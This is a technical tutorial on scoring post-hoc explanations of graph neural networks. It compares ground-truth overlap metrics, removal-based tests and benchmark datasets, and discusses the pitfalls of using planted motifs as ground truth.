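# How to evaluate post-hoc explanations of graph neural networks: ground-truth recall, removal-based and generation-based tests compared

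## Subgraph explanations and the questions a score can answer

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input and predicts something about it. A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes, and each node usually has a list of numbers called features. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are bonds. In an online discussion, the nodes can be users, with an edge wherever one user replied to another. A trained GNN might predict that a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations), but it outputs only a probability, with no reason for the prediction.

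Post-hoc explainers try to give the reason for a trained model's prediction without changing the model. Most of them return an explanatory subgraph, a small set of edges from the input and the nodes at their ends. This subgraph is meant to be the part of the input that drove the prediction, and the rest of the input is called the complement. Different explainers can return different subgraphs for the same prediction, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs a way to score it. The several kinds of score in use do not all measure the same thing.

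### Message passing and readout

Most GNNs compute by message passing. Each node holds a state, which at the start is its feature vector, and the model updates all the states in rounds, or layers. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, split a round into three steps. The model computes a message for every edge from the states at its two ends, each node aggregates the messages from its neighbours, and each node updates its state from that aggregate and its previous state:

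$$m_{ij} = \text{message}(h_i, h_j), \qquad m_i = \text{aggregate}(\{m_{ij} : j \in N(i)\}), \qquad h_i' = \text{update}(m_i, h_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state of node $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours.

In a graph of four nodes, A, B and C form a triangle and D is connected only to C. Every node starts at 1, and in each round its new state is its own state plus the sum of its neighbours' states. After one round A and B hold 3, C holds 4 and D holds 2. After two rounds A and B hold 10, C holds 12 and D holds 6, and the state of A now depends on D, although no edge joins them. If we delete the edge between A and B and run the two rounds again, A and B end at 6 and C at 10. The deletion changes C even though C is not an endpoint of that edge, which is one reason it is hard to isolate the contribution of a single edge.

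A real GNN also multiplies the states by learned weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Architectures differ largely in how they aggregate. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) compares eight architectures, including one that sums over neighbours, one that averages over them, and one that weights each neighbour by the degrees (edge counts) of the two nodes involved.

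In node classification, a small network takes each node's final state and outputs a class for that node. With three layers, only nodes within three steps can influence the result, so an explainer can ignore the rest of the graph. Graph classification assigns one class to the whole graph, so it needs an extra step called the readout, which combines all the node states into one vector by taking their mean, maximum or sum. With a sum readout after one round, the four-node graph gives 3 + 3 + 4 + 2 = 12, which equals the number of nodes plus twice the number of edges.

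### How explainers choose edges

The oldest approach uses gradients. It takes the derivative of the predicted class's output with respect to each input, for instance the weight of each edge, and treats large derivatives as a sign of importance. This fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ made all the difference. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the actual input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

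$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example the average gradient is one half, the distance is 2, and $x$ gets its full credit of 1.

Other explainers learn a mask. GNNExplainer (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives every edge a value between 0 and 1. It adjusts these values by gradient descent until the masked graph yields the prediction with high confidence, with a penalty on the size of the mask. It maximises the mutual information between the prediction $Y$ and the subgraph $G_S$, which is $H(Y) - H(Y \mid G_S)$. The term $H(Y)$ is fixed once the model is trained, so the method minimises the model's uncertainty given only the subgraph. It learns a new mask for every prediction. PGExplainer (Luo and colleagues) instead trains one small network across many graphs. For graph classification, that network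 takes the final states of an edge's two end nodes and outputs a score for the edge, so a new graph needs no retraining.

SubgraphX, introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021), searches directly for a subgraph instead of scoring edges. It starts from the full graph and prunes nodes one at a time using Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more of its trials on branches that have scored well. It rates each connected subgraph by its Shapley value, a weighted average of how much the output changes when the subgraph joins various sets of surrounding nodes. To simulate an absent node, it sets the node's features to zero but keeps its edges, because GNNs react strongly to changes in structure.

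GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX all choose their explanations by feeding altered graphs to the model and measuring how its output changes. An evaluation that scores explanations in much the same way will tend to favour these methods for that reason alone.

### From edge scores to a subgraph

A gradient or a mask gives a number for every edge. To get a subgraph, the evaluator chooses a size budget $K$, ranks the edges and keeps the top $K$. Ying and colleagues set $K$ to the size of the planted pattern on synthetic data and to 10 on real data. Using the planted pattern's size gives the explainer information that no user would have. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead keeps a fixed share of the edges, 15% or 20% depending on the dataset. But on a graph of 26 edges, 15% is about four edges, which cannot cover a six-edge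 pattern however good the ranking is.

Sparsity expresses the same choice as a fraction:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edges in the explanation}}{\text{edges in the graph}}$$

An explanation that keeps six of 26 edges has a sparsity of 0.77. Yuan and colleagues compare explainers only at similar sparsity, because smaller subgraphs tend to matter less to the output and a method could otherwise look better just by returning more of the graph. The entire input is a perfectly faithful explanation of the prediction, as Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) point out in *BAGEL*, but it is useless.

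Papers define sparsity differently. Rathee and colleagues compute it as the entropy of the mask, so compact explanations score low, whereas they score high under the formula above. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) also uses a fraction, but counts subgraphs rather than edges. Sparsity figures from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

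### The recurring datasets

Papers in this area reuse the same few datasets. In the synthetic ones, a small pattern, or motif, attached to a random base graph determines the label.

| Dataset | Graphs | A typical graph | Classes | Usual reference explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | 1,000 | random base plus one motif, 25 nodes | house, five-node cycle | the motif |
| TR3 | 3,000 | random tree plus one motif | house, cycle, crane | the motif |
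| MUTAG | 188 | molecule of about 18 atoms | mutagenic or not | carbon rings, NO₂ groups |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 | molecule of about 30 atoms | mutagenic or not | NH₂ and NO₂ groups |
| MNIST superpixels | 70,000 | handwritten digit as 75 patches of pixels | ten digits | the patches that form the digit |

The figures for BA-2Motifs and MUTAG come from Yuan and colleagues, those for Mutagenicity from Luo and colleagues, and those for TR3 and the superpixels from Wu and colleagues. "BA" stands for Barabási–Albert, a method for generating random graphs in which new nodes are more likely to attach to nodes that already have many edges. *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses BA3, another motif set of this type, alongside TR3. The best-known node-classification set is BA-Shapes, a single graph with 80 houses attached,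 where the model must tell the top, middle and bottom of a house from each other and from the base.

A score "on MUTAG" may refer to either of two datasets, one more than twenty times the size of the other. Ying and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both call the set of 4,337 molecules "MUTAG", and Fang and colleagues use Mutagenicity but head their results "MUTAG".

The correct explanation for a molecule is also less settled than the table suggests. Luo and colleagues observe that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so they treat rings as background and fault GNNExplainer for returning them. Yuan and colleagues, working with the small MUTAG dataset, count SubgraphX's selection of carbon rings as a success. Both groups appeal to chemistry and cite the same 1991 study of nitro compounds. An overlap score on these molecules has no clear meaning unless the evaluator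 first decides whether rings belong in the reference explanation.

### Label rule, decision process and persuasion

Even an undisputed reference describes the data and not necessarily the model. On BA-2Motifs, for example, a GNN may be able to classify graphs by their number of edges instead of by their motifs. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge. A connected graph of 25 nodes without cycles has 24 edges; a cycle motif brings that to 25 and a house to 26. Yuan and colleagues report an average of 25.48, about what an even mix would give if the base graphs contain no cycles of their own. Every node starts with features that are all ones, so one round of the simple summing rule from the four-node example, followed by a sum readout, would give 25 + 2 × 25 = 75 for a cycle graph and 25 + 2 × 26 = 77 for a house graph. A GNN with a threshold of 76 would classify nearly every graph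 correctly without detecting the house motif.

The label rule in this case is "contains a house". The decision process, the rule that the trained model follows, is "has more than 25 edges". An explainer that returned the house would correctly identify the pattern that determines the label but would misdescribe the model, which counts every edge equally. The edge count is a shortcut, a feature other than the planted pattern that also predicts the label. This example does not show that GNNs trained on BA-2Motifs use this shortcut, but high accuracy does not rule it out.

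A score for an explanation can therefore answer at least three different questions:

- Does the subgraph match the label rule?
- Does it match the decision process?
- Would it convince a person?

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the model's decision process and plausible if it agrees with a ground truth, whether planted in the data or annotated by people. Rathee and colleagues use "plausibility" only for agreement with human rationales. They object to calling this agreement accuracy, because the model may have reached its decision differently than the people did. They also consider plausibility more a test of the model than of the explainer. A low score therefore does not necessarily indicate a poor explainer. If the model has learned to count edges, a faithful explainer should disagree with the planted house motif, and its low plausibility is useful information about the model.

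Overlap tests assess an explanation against the label rule by comparing the explanatory subgraph with the planted one, for instance by recall, the share of ground-truth edges that the explanation contains. The other tests aim to assess it against the model's decision process. Removal-based tests delete the explanation, or everything else, and measure the change in the model's output, known as fidelity. Their weakness is that the remaining graph may be out-of-distribution (OOD), unlike anything the model saw in training. Generation-based tests first use a generative model to complete the explanation into a realistic full graph. Other tests perturb only part of the graph outside the explanation, or train the model further.

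Measuring how persuasive an explanation is requires human judges. Wu and colleagues asked 70 volunteers to pick the best explanations for predictions about the sentiment of movie reviews, on graphs whose nodes are words and for which no ground truth exists. The volunteers' choices can show that "weak" and "n't funny" look like good reasons to call a review negative, but not whether the model used them. Similarly, a person would point to the strokes of a digit in the superpixel graphs, while a classifier might rely on the empty space around them.

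### Why every test is a stand-in

None of these tests compares an explanation with the actual basis for the model's prediction, because nobody has that basis in a form that allows the comparison. Anyone with the weights can recompute every message in every round, but those numbers don't identify which edges mattered. Wu and colleagues concede that their ground-truth subgraphs may not fit the model's decision process exactly, but defend using them because they contain enough information to determine the class.

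Sundararajan and colleagues reported early on that no empirical test they could think of separated artefacts of altering the input from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms. If an explainer returns the carbon ring of a mutagenic molecule, and deleting the ring barely changes the model's output, the same score could arise in three ways. The explainer may have picked the wrong part. The model may use both the ring and an NO₂ group, with either one enough by itself. Or the model may depend on the ring, but happen to give a similar output for the remaining fragment, which could never exist as a molecule.

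Changing the model's training can narrow the gap by making part of its decision process known. Rathee and colleagues take nodes with incorrect labels, add decoy edges from each one to training nodes that share its label, and retrain the model. If a node's prediction then changes, the decoys are the likely cause, and a good explanation should include them. The decoys are better evidence than a planted motif, which the model may have ignored. But the test covers only the nodes whose predictions changed, and it evaluates explanations of the retrained model rather than the original.

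## Scoring against planted ground truth: recall, precision and overlap

An overlap test starts with a ground-truth mask, which marks each edge as inside or outside the planted pattern. The evaluator takes the explainer's top edges, up to the size budget, and scores how well they match the mask. The evaluator then averages the scores over the test graphs that the model classifies correctly.

Leaving out misclassified graphs matters because the ground-truth mask explains the true label, which the model didn't predict. If a GNN mistakes a house graph for a cycle graph, the house doesn't explain the mistake. Published scores often include misclassified graphs. Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that all the papers they surveyed tested explainers on a mix of correct and wrong predictions.

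### Counting edges

Once the budget is fixed, every edge falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are pattern edges that the explainer returned, and false negatives (FN) are pattern edges that it missed. False positives (FP) are returned edges outside the pattern, and true negatives (TN) are all the rest. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

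$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

Recall is the share of the pattern that the explanation contains, and precision is the share of the explanation that belongs to the pattern. The Jaccard index is the number of edges the two subgraphs share, divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them.

Suppose a 26-edge graph contains a six-edge house, as in BA-2Motifs, and an explainer returns eight edges, five of them in the house. Then TP = 5, FP = 3, FN = 1 and TN = 17. The table compares this explanation with four others that need no explainer.

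| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Jaccard | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explainer's eight edges | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 22/26 = 0.85 |
| The house plus two other edges | 1 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 | 24/26 = 0.92 |
| Eight random edges (expected) | 8/26 = 0.31 | 6/26 = 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| The whole graph | 1 | 6/26 = 0.23 | 6/26 = 0.23 | 6/26 = 0.23 |
| No edges | 0 | undefined | 0 | 20/26 = 0.77 |

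Recall never falls as the explanation grows, and the whole graph gets a perfect score, so a recall figure means little unless the budget is also reported. Plain accuracy favours explanations that are too small, because most edges lie outside the house. Returning no edges scores 0.77, well above the score for eight random edges and not far below the explainer's. In a graph of 200 edges with the same house, an empty explanation would score 0.97.

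An explainer has to beat the scores in the random row. Fewer than one in 200 random draws of eight edges would contain five or more house edges, so the explainer's result is unlikely to be luck, even on this single graph. With a budget of eight edges, no explainer can exceed a Jaccard of 0.75, the score in the row for the house plus two other edges.

Papers also report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.71 here. On any single graph, F1 and Jaccard rank explanations in the same order. The word "accuracy" is more confusing because papers use it for different measures. In *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, Himmelhuber, Joblin and colleagues (2021) found it used for the rate at which important edges match the ground truth, for the share of explanations that count as correct, and, by Luo and colleagues, for AUROC, a ranking measure. Amara and colleagues use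 it for F1.

### Scoring the ranking instead of the cut

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no budget. It is the probability that a randomly chosen edge of the pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen edge outside it, with ties counting half. If $P$ is the set of pattern edges, $N$ the set of other edges and $s$ the explainer's score, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|P|\,|N|} \sum_{p \in P} \sum_{n \in N} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_p > s_n] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_p = s_n] \right)$$

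A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, whatever the size of the pattern. In the example, suppose the house edges take ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 12. Pairing each of the 6 house edges with each of the 20 other edges gives 120 pairs. The house edge ranks higher in 111 of them, so AUROC is 111/120, or about 0.93.

That figure looks much better than a precision of 0.63. If the base graph gains 200 edges and the explainer ranks them all last, AUROC rises to 0.99, although the eight edges that a user would see are the same as before. Average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the pattern edges, stays at 0.84.

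In practice, an explanation can miss about half of the planted house even when AUROC is 0.98. Himmelhuber and colleagues ran GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes. For nodes at the top of a house, its AUROC was 0.98, but the area under the precision-recall curve (close to average precision) was 0.69 and recall at six edges was 0.65. For the shoulder nodes, where the roof meets the walls, the figures were 0.98, 0.51 and 0.51.

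### What the budget does to the score

Himmelhuber and colleagues also raised the budget from six edges to 20. GNNExplainer's recall rose from 0.65 to 0.98 for top nodes and from 0.52 to 0.97 for nodes in the planted six-node cycles of another dataset. Their definition of recall is muddled because it counts returned edges outside the pattern as false negatives, but the reported values still rise with the budget, as recall should. Precision could not have risen this way, because 20 edges that include a complete six-edge pattern have a precision of 0.3.

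When the budget is six edges, the size of the pattern, each false positive takes the place of a pattern edge, so recall and precision are equal. Because setting the budget this way uses part of the ground truth, Himmelhuber and colleagues prefer to search for the best cutoff on a test set. That search still needs a criterion for "best", and if the criterion is overlap, applying it also requires ground truth.

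Other ways to cut the ranking make methods harder to compare. With a fixed threshold on the edge scores, the size of the explanation depends on the explainer, because some methods score even their most important edges below 0.5. With a fixed sparsity, the size depends on the dataset. Amara and colleagues prefer a fixed number of edges for this reason. They also distinguish directed from undirected counts. If the software stores each connection as two directed edges, a limit of six edges may cover only three of the six connections in a house, which caps recall at one half.

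### When several explanations are valid

A molecule with two benzene rings contains benzene twice over, and either ring is enough to fix the label. If the mask marks both rings, an explainer that returns exactly one of them gets a recall and a Jaccard of only 0.5. Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*, therefore compare the explanation with every valid mask and keep the best result. They call the score Graph Explanation Accuracy (GEA), although it is a Jaccard index:

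$$\text{GEA}(\zeta, M^p) = \max_{M^g \in \zeta} \text{Jaccard}(M^g, M^p)$$

Here $M^p$ is the explainer's mask and $\zeta$ is the set of valid ground-truth masks. Returning one whole ring now scores 1. The score still depends on which masks $\zeta$ includes. An explainer that returns half of each ring scores 0.5 if $\zeta$ includes the two rings together, and 0.33 if it includes only the separate rings.

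Taking a maximum can only raise a score, even for random explanations, so the random baseline has to use the same maximum.

### Molecules with balanced labels

The planted motifs in BA-2Motifs and BA-Shapes give an exact mask, but the graphs are artificial. Molecules are more realistic, and they also give a ground-truth mask as long as the label depends on a substructure that software can find. *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used tasks such as "contains both fluoride and a carbonyl group". The data contain equal numbers of molecules with both groups, only fluoride, only a carbonyl group, and neither.

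The balance limits the accuracy a model can reach with a partial rule. A GNN that detected only fluoride would be wrong on every molecule with fluoride and no carbonyl, and would reach 75% accuracy. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues trained 195 configurations of each architecture and scored explanations only for the top tenth, all of which exceeded 95%. Those models must have used more than just one of the two groups, though they could still have relied on a third feature that happens to occur with the groups.

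They scored explanations by AUROC over atoms, again taking the maximum over valid masks. Integrated Gradients and class activation mapping (CAM), which weights each node's final state by its contribution to the class output, scored highest across tasks and architectures. Overlap tended to decline late in training, and the timing of the decline was unrelated to how well the model generalised. The same explainer can therefore score differently on two models that predict equally well.

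### ShapeGGen and GraphXAI

Agarwal and colleagues built ShapeGGen, a generator in their benchmarking library GraphXAI, to avoid several known faults of the older synthetic datasets: more than one valid explanation per label, patterns that a trivial method can recover, and models too weak to have learned the pattern.

ShapeGGen makes one large graph for node classification. For the standard dataset, SG-Base, it starts with 1,200 house motifs and grows each into a cluster of about 11 nodes, attaching new nodes preferentially to those with many edges. It then links the clusters, rejecting any link that would give a node more than two houses within one step. A node's label records whether it has one or two houses within that distance, so the model has to count houses. Each node also has 11 features, four of which correlate with the label. Other settings change the motif, the share of useful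 features, or whether connected nodes tend to have similar features.

By the paper's definitions, a node's label depends only on houses within one step of it, but the ground-truth mask marks every house node within three steps, the range of the three-layer GNN. An explainer that returned only the houses that determine the label could therefore lose recall for leaving out the others.

GraphXAI also includes molecular data. Its MUTAG, a third dataset with that name, contains 1,768 of the 4,337 molecules, selected so that the label always agrees with the presence or absence of certain toxic groups. The table gives the GEA of eight explainers on node masks, each keeping the top 25% of nodes. GradCAM and guided backpropagation are variants of the gradient method, and PGMExplainer fits a simple probabilistic model to the network's outputs on perturbed inputs.

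| Explainer | SG-Base | Benzene | Fluoride and carbonyl | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 0.324 | 0.371 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| GradCAM | 0.222 | 0.291 | 0.005 | 0.085 |
| PGExplainer | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.194 | 0.205 | 0.089 | 0.036 |
| Gradient | 0.193 | 0.122 | 0.132 | 0.022 |
| Random | 0.148 | 0.108 | 0.087 | 0.044 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.049 |
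| PGMExplainer | 0.133 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.042 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.102 | 0.129 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

SubgraphX leads on SG-Base and benzene but falls far below random on fluoride and carbonyl, so a ranking from one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Three of the eight explainers do worse than random on SG-Base and five do on MUTAG, though most of the MUTAG differences are within the margin of error. The budget partly explains the low MUTAG scores. A quarter of a 29-atom molecule is about seven atoms, and a nitro group (NO₂) has three, so even a perfect ranking would score only 3/7, or 0.43.

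The random baseline also needs checking. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the SG-Base test with a different GNN architecture, the random score fell from 0.148 to 0.075. Random masks don't depend on the model, so the change presumably comes from the set-up, such as the choice of nodes to score. GNNExplainer's score barely changed, from 0.102 to 0.103, but it went from worse than random to better than random.

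Agarwal and colleagues conclude that explainers fail on large ground-truth explanations. Their evidence is an unfaithfulness measure, which compares the model's output on the full input with its output on the explanation alone, rather than an overlap score. Unfaithfulness averaged 0.75 on graphs with planted houses and was about 60% lower on graphs with planted triangles. I would not rely on the size of that gap, because unfaithfulness averages only about 0.48 over the same eight explainers in the paper's main results for SG-Base, which also has planted houses. The triangle and house graphs also differ slightly in cluster size and in how well the features separate the classes.

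### B-XAIC

*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) combines real molecules with labels that follow exactly from their structure. It uses 50,000 drug-like molecules from the public database ChEMBL and defines seven tasks. Three are to detect particular atoms, namely boron, phosphorus and halogens. Two are to detect larger patterns, namely indole (two fused rings) and a list of structures known to cause false positives in drug screening. The last two are to determine whether a molecule has more than four rings and whether any ring has more than six atoms.

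The share of a molecule's atoms that are relevant ranges from about 4% in the boron task to 64% in the ring-counting task. The precision of a random explanation would vary just as widely, so AUROC, with its fixed chance level of 0.5, is a reasonable choice for comparing tasks. But AUROC is undefined when the ground-truth mask is empty, as it is for a molecule without boron in the boron task. Proszewska and colleagues score these cases separately, passing an explanation if no atom or edge score lies more than 1.5 times the interquartile range beyond the quartiles. This test catches explainers that highlight atoms or edges even when no particular part of the molecule decides the label.

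They report mainly on a GNN that sums over neighbours. Its F1 as a classifier was above 98% on five tasks and about 93% on the other two. The explanations were much weaker:

| Explainer | Atoms: empty-mask pass rate | Atoms: AUROC | Edges: empty-mask pass rate | Edges: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
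| GNNExplainer | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Gradient methods found the relevant atoms best but often highlighted atoms when there was nothing to find. GNNExplainer did the reverse, and its AUROC was barely above chance. Proszewska and colleagues suspect that some explainers highlight atoms next to the right ones because message passing spreads information to neighbouring nodes. Overlap scores don't distinguish near misses from distant ones, so in the boron task, marking the carbon bonded to the boron counts the same as marking an atom at the other end of the molecule.

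The benchmark ranks explainers by the average of the two scores, but the scores are informative only when read separately, because an explanation with no content could top both the atom and edge rankings. An explainer that gave every atom the same score would have no outliers, so it would pass every empty-mask case, and its ties would give an AUROC of 0.5. Its average would be 0.75, while the best combination of model and explainer in the benchmark reached 0.69 on atoms and 0.68 on edges.

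On the harder tasks, especially the screening patterns, explanations tended to have higher AUROC when the model classified better. A low score may therefore reflect a model that never learned the pattern, and Proszewska and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

### Baselines that never consult the model

A random explanation is a weak baseline because it doesn't use the graph's structure. In BA-Shapes and similar datasets, the ground truth for a node is the motif that contains it, so a method that returns the edges nearest to the node will recover much of that motif without running the GNN.

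Personalized PageRank refines the same idea. It scores each part of the graph by how often a walker visits it when the walker starts at the target node, follows random edges and keeps jumping back to the start. A house has few links to the rest of the graph, so a walker who starts inside it tends to stay there.

Amara and colleagues compared twelve methods, including random scores, distance to the target and personalized PageRank, which doesn't use the model. On the planted-motif datasets, with the budget equal to the motif's size, PageRank had the highest F1, and the plain gradient method was among the lowest on every dataset. PageRank also led on these datasets under a removal-based score that needs no ground truth. On ten real datasets, the gradient method ranked first overall on the same removal-based score, and PageRank no longer picked out the important edges. A high overlap score on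 planted motifs is therefore weak evidence that an explainer has extracted anything from the model.

A structural shortcut can also exist in graph classification, where there is no target node to start from. If the base graphs of BA-2Motifs contain no cycles, as their edge counts suggest, repeatedly deleting every node that has only one edge leaves just the motif. In the 26-edge example, exactly the six edges of the house remain, so recall, precision and Jaccard all equal 1. The procedure would return the same answer for any GNN because it uses only the graph's structure.

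Running the explainer on an untrained network is a more direct check. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues did this with randomly initialised models on their tasks, and the explanations matched the ground truth no better than random explanations did. The scores for their trained models therefore depended on something the networks had learned, not just on the shape of the molecules.

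## What ground truth can certify when the model may have learned another rule

The comparison with untrained networks shows that an overlap score can depend on what a model has learned, but not that the model has learned the label rule. If an explainer has low recall, meaning that it returns few of the planted edges, the obvious conclusion is that the explainer is bad. That conclusion needs four premises:

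- The motif is the only thing in the data that predicts the label.
- The model learned to detect the motif.
- The model uses all of the motif.
- An explainer cannot find the motif without consulting the model.

The last premise matters because someone who calls a low-scoring explainer bad usually prefers a high-scoring one, which may have found the motif from the graph's structure alone. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes pitfalls that undermine this reasoning: bias terms, redundant evidence, trivial explanations, and models that perform poorly or process the wrong part of the graph.

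### Bias terms

A bias term is a constant that a network adds regardless of the input. It lets a two-class model predict one class by default and detect only evidence for the other.

Müller, Martinkus and colleagues (2022), in *DT+GNN*, found this behaviour on BA-2Motifs. DT+GNN is a GNN whose rule people can read because small decision trees replace its learned functions. It classifies the graphs correctly without detecting cycles. Its last tree counts the nodes whose state marks them as part of a house, and the model predicts "house" if there are at least five and "cycle" otherwise.

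A faithful explainer then has no particular edges to return for a cycle graph. If it returned five random edges out of 25, its expected recall would be 0.2. Even with perfect recall on house graphs, it would average only 0.6 over a balanced test set. Reporting recall separately for each class would reveal the problem.

### Redundant evidence

A model may also need only part of the motif. In the Tree-Cycles dataset, six-node cycles are attached to a balanced binary tree, and the task is to tell cycle nodes from tree nodes. Apart from the root, no tree node has exactly two edges, so DT+GNN labels a node as part of a cycle if it has neighbours with two edges each. It decides after two layers, before any node has received information from the opposite node in its cycle, so only four of the six cycle edges can affect the decision. An explanation limited to relevant edges therefore has a recall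 of at most 0.67. Himmelhuber and colleagues measured a recall of about 0.5 for GNNExplainer on planted six-node cycles. If their model used a similar rule, that result is less poor than it looks, because the maximum would be about 0.67 rather than 1.

Himmelhuber and colleagues found redundancy in the house motif as well. On BA-Shapes, the complete house leads the GNN to the correct class in nearly all cases, but so do the square and the triangle inside it. They propose searching for the most compact motif that still gives a confident, correct prediction and using it as the ground truth for that GNN. The search takes extra work and relies on the model's output for isolated fragments.

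Redundant edges in the ground truth can reverse a ranking of explainers. Suppose a model recognises house graphs by the triangle at the top, which has three of the house's six edges. One explainer returns the triangle and three edges outside the house, for a recall of 0.50. Another returns the square and two edges outside the house, for a recall of 0.67. The second explanation scores higher, although it contains only one of the three edges that the model uses.

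When several subgraphs lead to the same output, even a single explainer may select different ones on different runs. In *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran GNNExplainer twice on the same positively labelled film-review sentence. The first run selected "definitely win some hearts", and the second selected "win academy awards", although the sentence says the film won't win any. The paper attributes the difference both to there being several sufficient subgraphs and to the model's unreliable behaviour on fragments unlike its training data.

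### Weak models and trivial explanations

Zhao and colleagues add that poorly trained GNNs make such problems worse. If a model often misses the motif, an explainer can't be expected to find it in the model's reasoning. Evaluators can detect this problem from the model's low accuracy, but an architecture that forces the model to process irrelevant parts of the graph is harder to notice. Message passing, for example, mixes the state of a motif node with the states of its neighbours in the base graph, whether or not they help the model make its prediction.

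Trivial explanations cause the opposite error, in which a method scores high without extracting anything from the model, as personalized PageRank does on the planted-motif datasets.

### Molecules without a contrast class

In the small MUTAG dataset of 188 molecules, the presence of a nitro group (NO₂) cannot be the label rule, although papers often use it as the reference explanation for why a molecule is mutagenic. Müller and colleagues point out that every molecule in this dataset has a nitro group, including the non-mutagenic ones. A model that relied only on its presence would therefore give every molecule the same prediction.

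DT+GNN found a different rule that is 89% accurate. It predicts "mutagenic" if a molecule has at least four atoms that each have three neighbours, none of which is an end atom such as the oxygen in a nitro group. Such atoms occur where two carbon rings join and where a nitro group attaches to a ring, so the count reflects the size and branching of the ring system more than the presence of NO₂. An explainer faithful to this rule would have low recall against the nitro groups. Some models could still depend on the number or position of the groups, but marking every nitro group doesn't capture that either.

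The larger Mutagenicity dataset and GraphXAI's filtered version of it don't have this problem. Calling all three "MUTAG" can therefore lead researchers to take an annotation that makes sense for one dataset and apply it to another where it explains nothing.

### Three benchmarks designed to avoid these problems

Despite its title, *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* doesn't reject ground truth. It introduced three synthetic benchmarks, called Infection, Community and Negative Evidence. Müller and colleagues used Infection and Negative Evidence to test DT+GNN, and *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) used the same two to test explainers.

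In Infection, some nodes of a random directed graph are infected, and the model predicts the length of the shortest path from an infected node to the target. The ground truth is that path. If there is only one shortest path, removing any of its edges changes the distance, so no part of it is redundant. Returning nearby edges doesn't work well, because most of them aren't on the path. In He and colleagues' version, each of the 1,000 nodes has about four incoming edges, so about 84 edges lie within three steps of a target, and a three-step path uses three of them.

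Two of the old problems remain for some nodes. A node with several equally short paths to an infection has redundant evidence, and a node five or more steps from any infection has no path for the explainer to return. He and colleagues excluded both kinds of node when they tested whether an explainer recovers the path.

In Negative Evidence, a graph has 10 red nodes, 10 blue nodes and 1,980 white ones. The model predicts whether a white node has more red or more blue neighbours. If the answer is red, edges to red neighbours support the prediction, edges to blue neighbours count against it, and edges to white neighbours are irrelevant. A good explanation should distinguish these three kinds of edge.

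He and colleagues trained a one-layer linear GNN without bias terms on this task, and it reached perfect accuracy. The model only adds up a learned weight for each neighbour's colour, so there is little doubt about how it produces its output. The gradient of the output with respect to each edge matched the ground truth: it was positive for supporting edges, negative for opposing edges and near zero for the rest.

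GNNExplainer, by contrast, gave opposing and irrelevant edges the same score of about zero. He and colleagues explain that during gradient descent, an edge's mask value moves towards 1 if raising it always makes the model more confident, and towards 0 if raising it always makes the model less confident. The penalty on mask size also pushes irrelevant edges to 0. The resulting masks were almost identical to a list of the edges with positive gradients, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction).

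He and colleagues recovered the missing information by running GNNExplainer for the opposite class, which returned the opposing edges. The first mask minus the second had a cosine similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients. In this case the low overlap does indicate a fault in the explainer, because the model is simple enough to rule out other causes.

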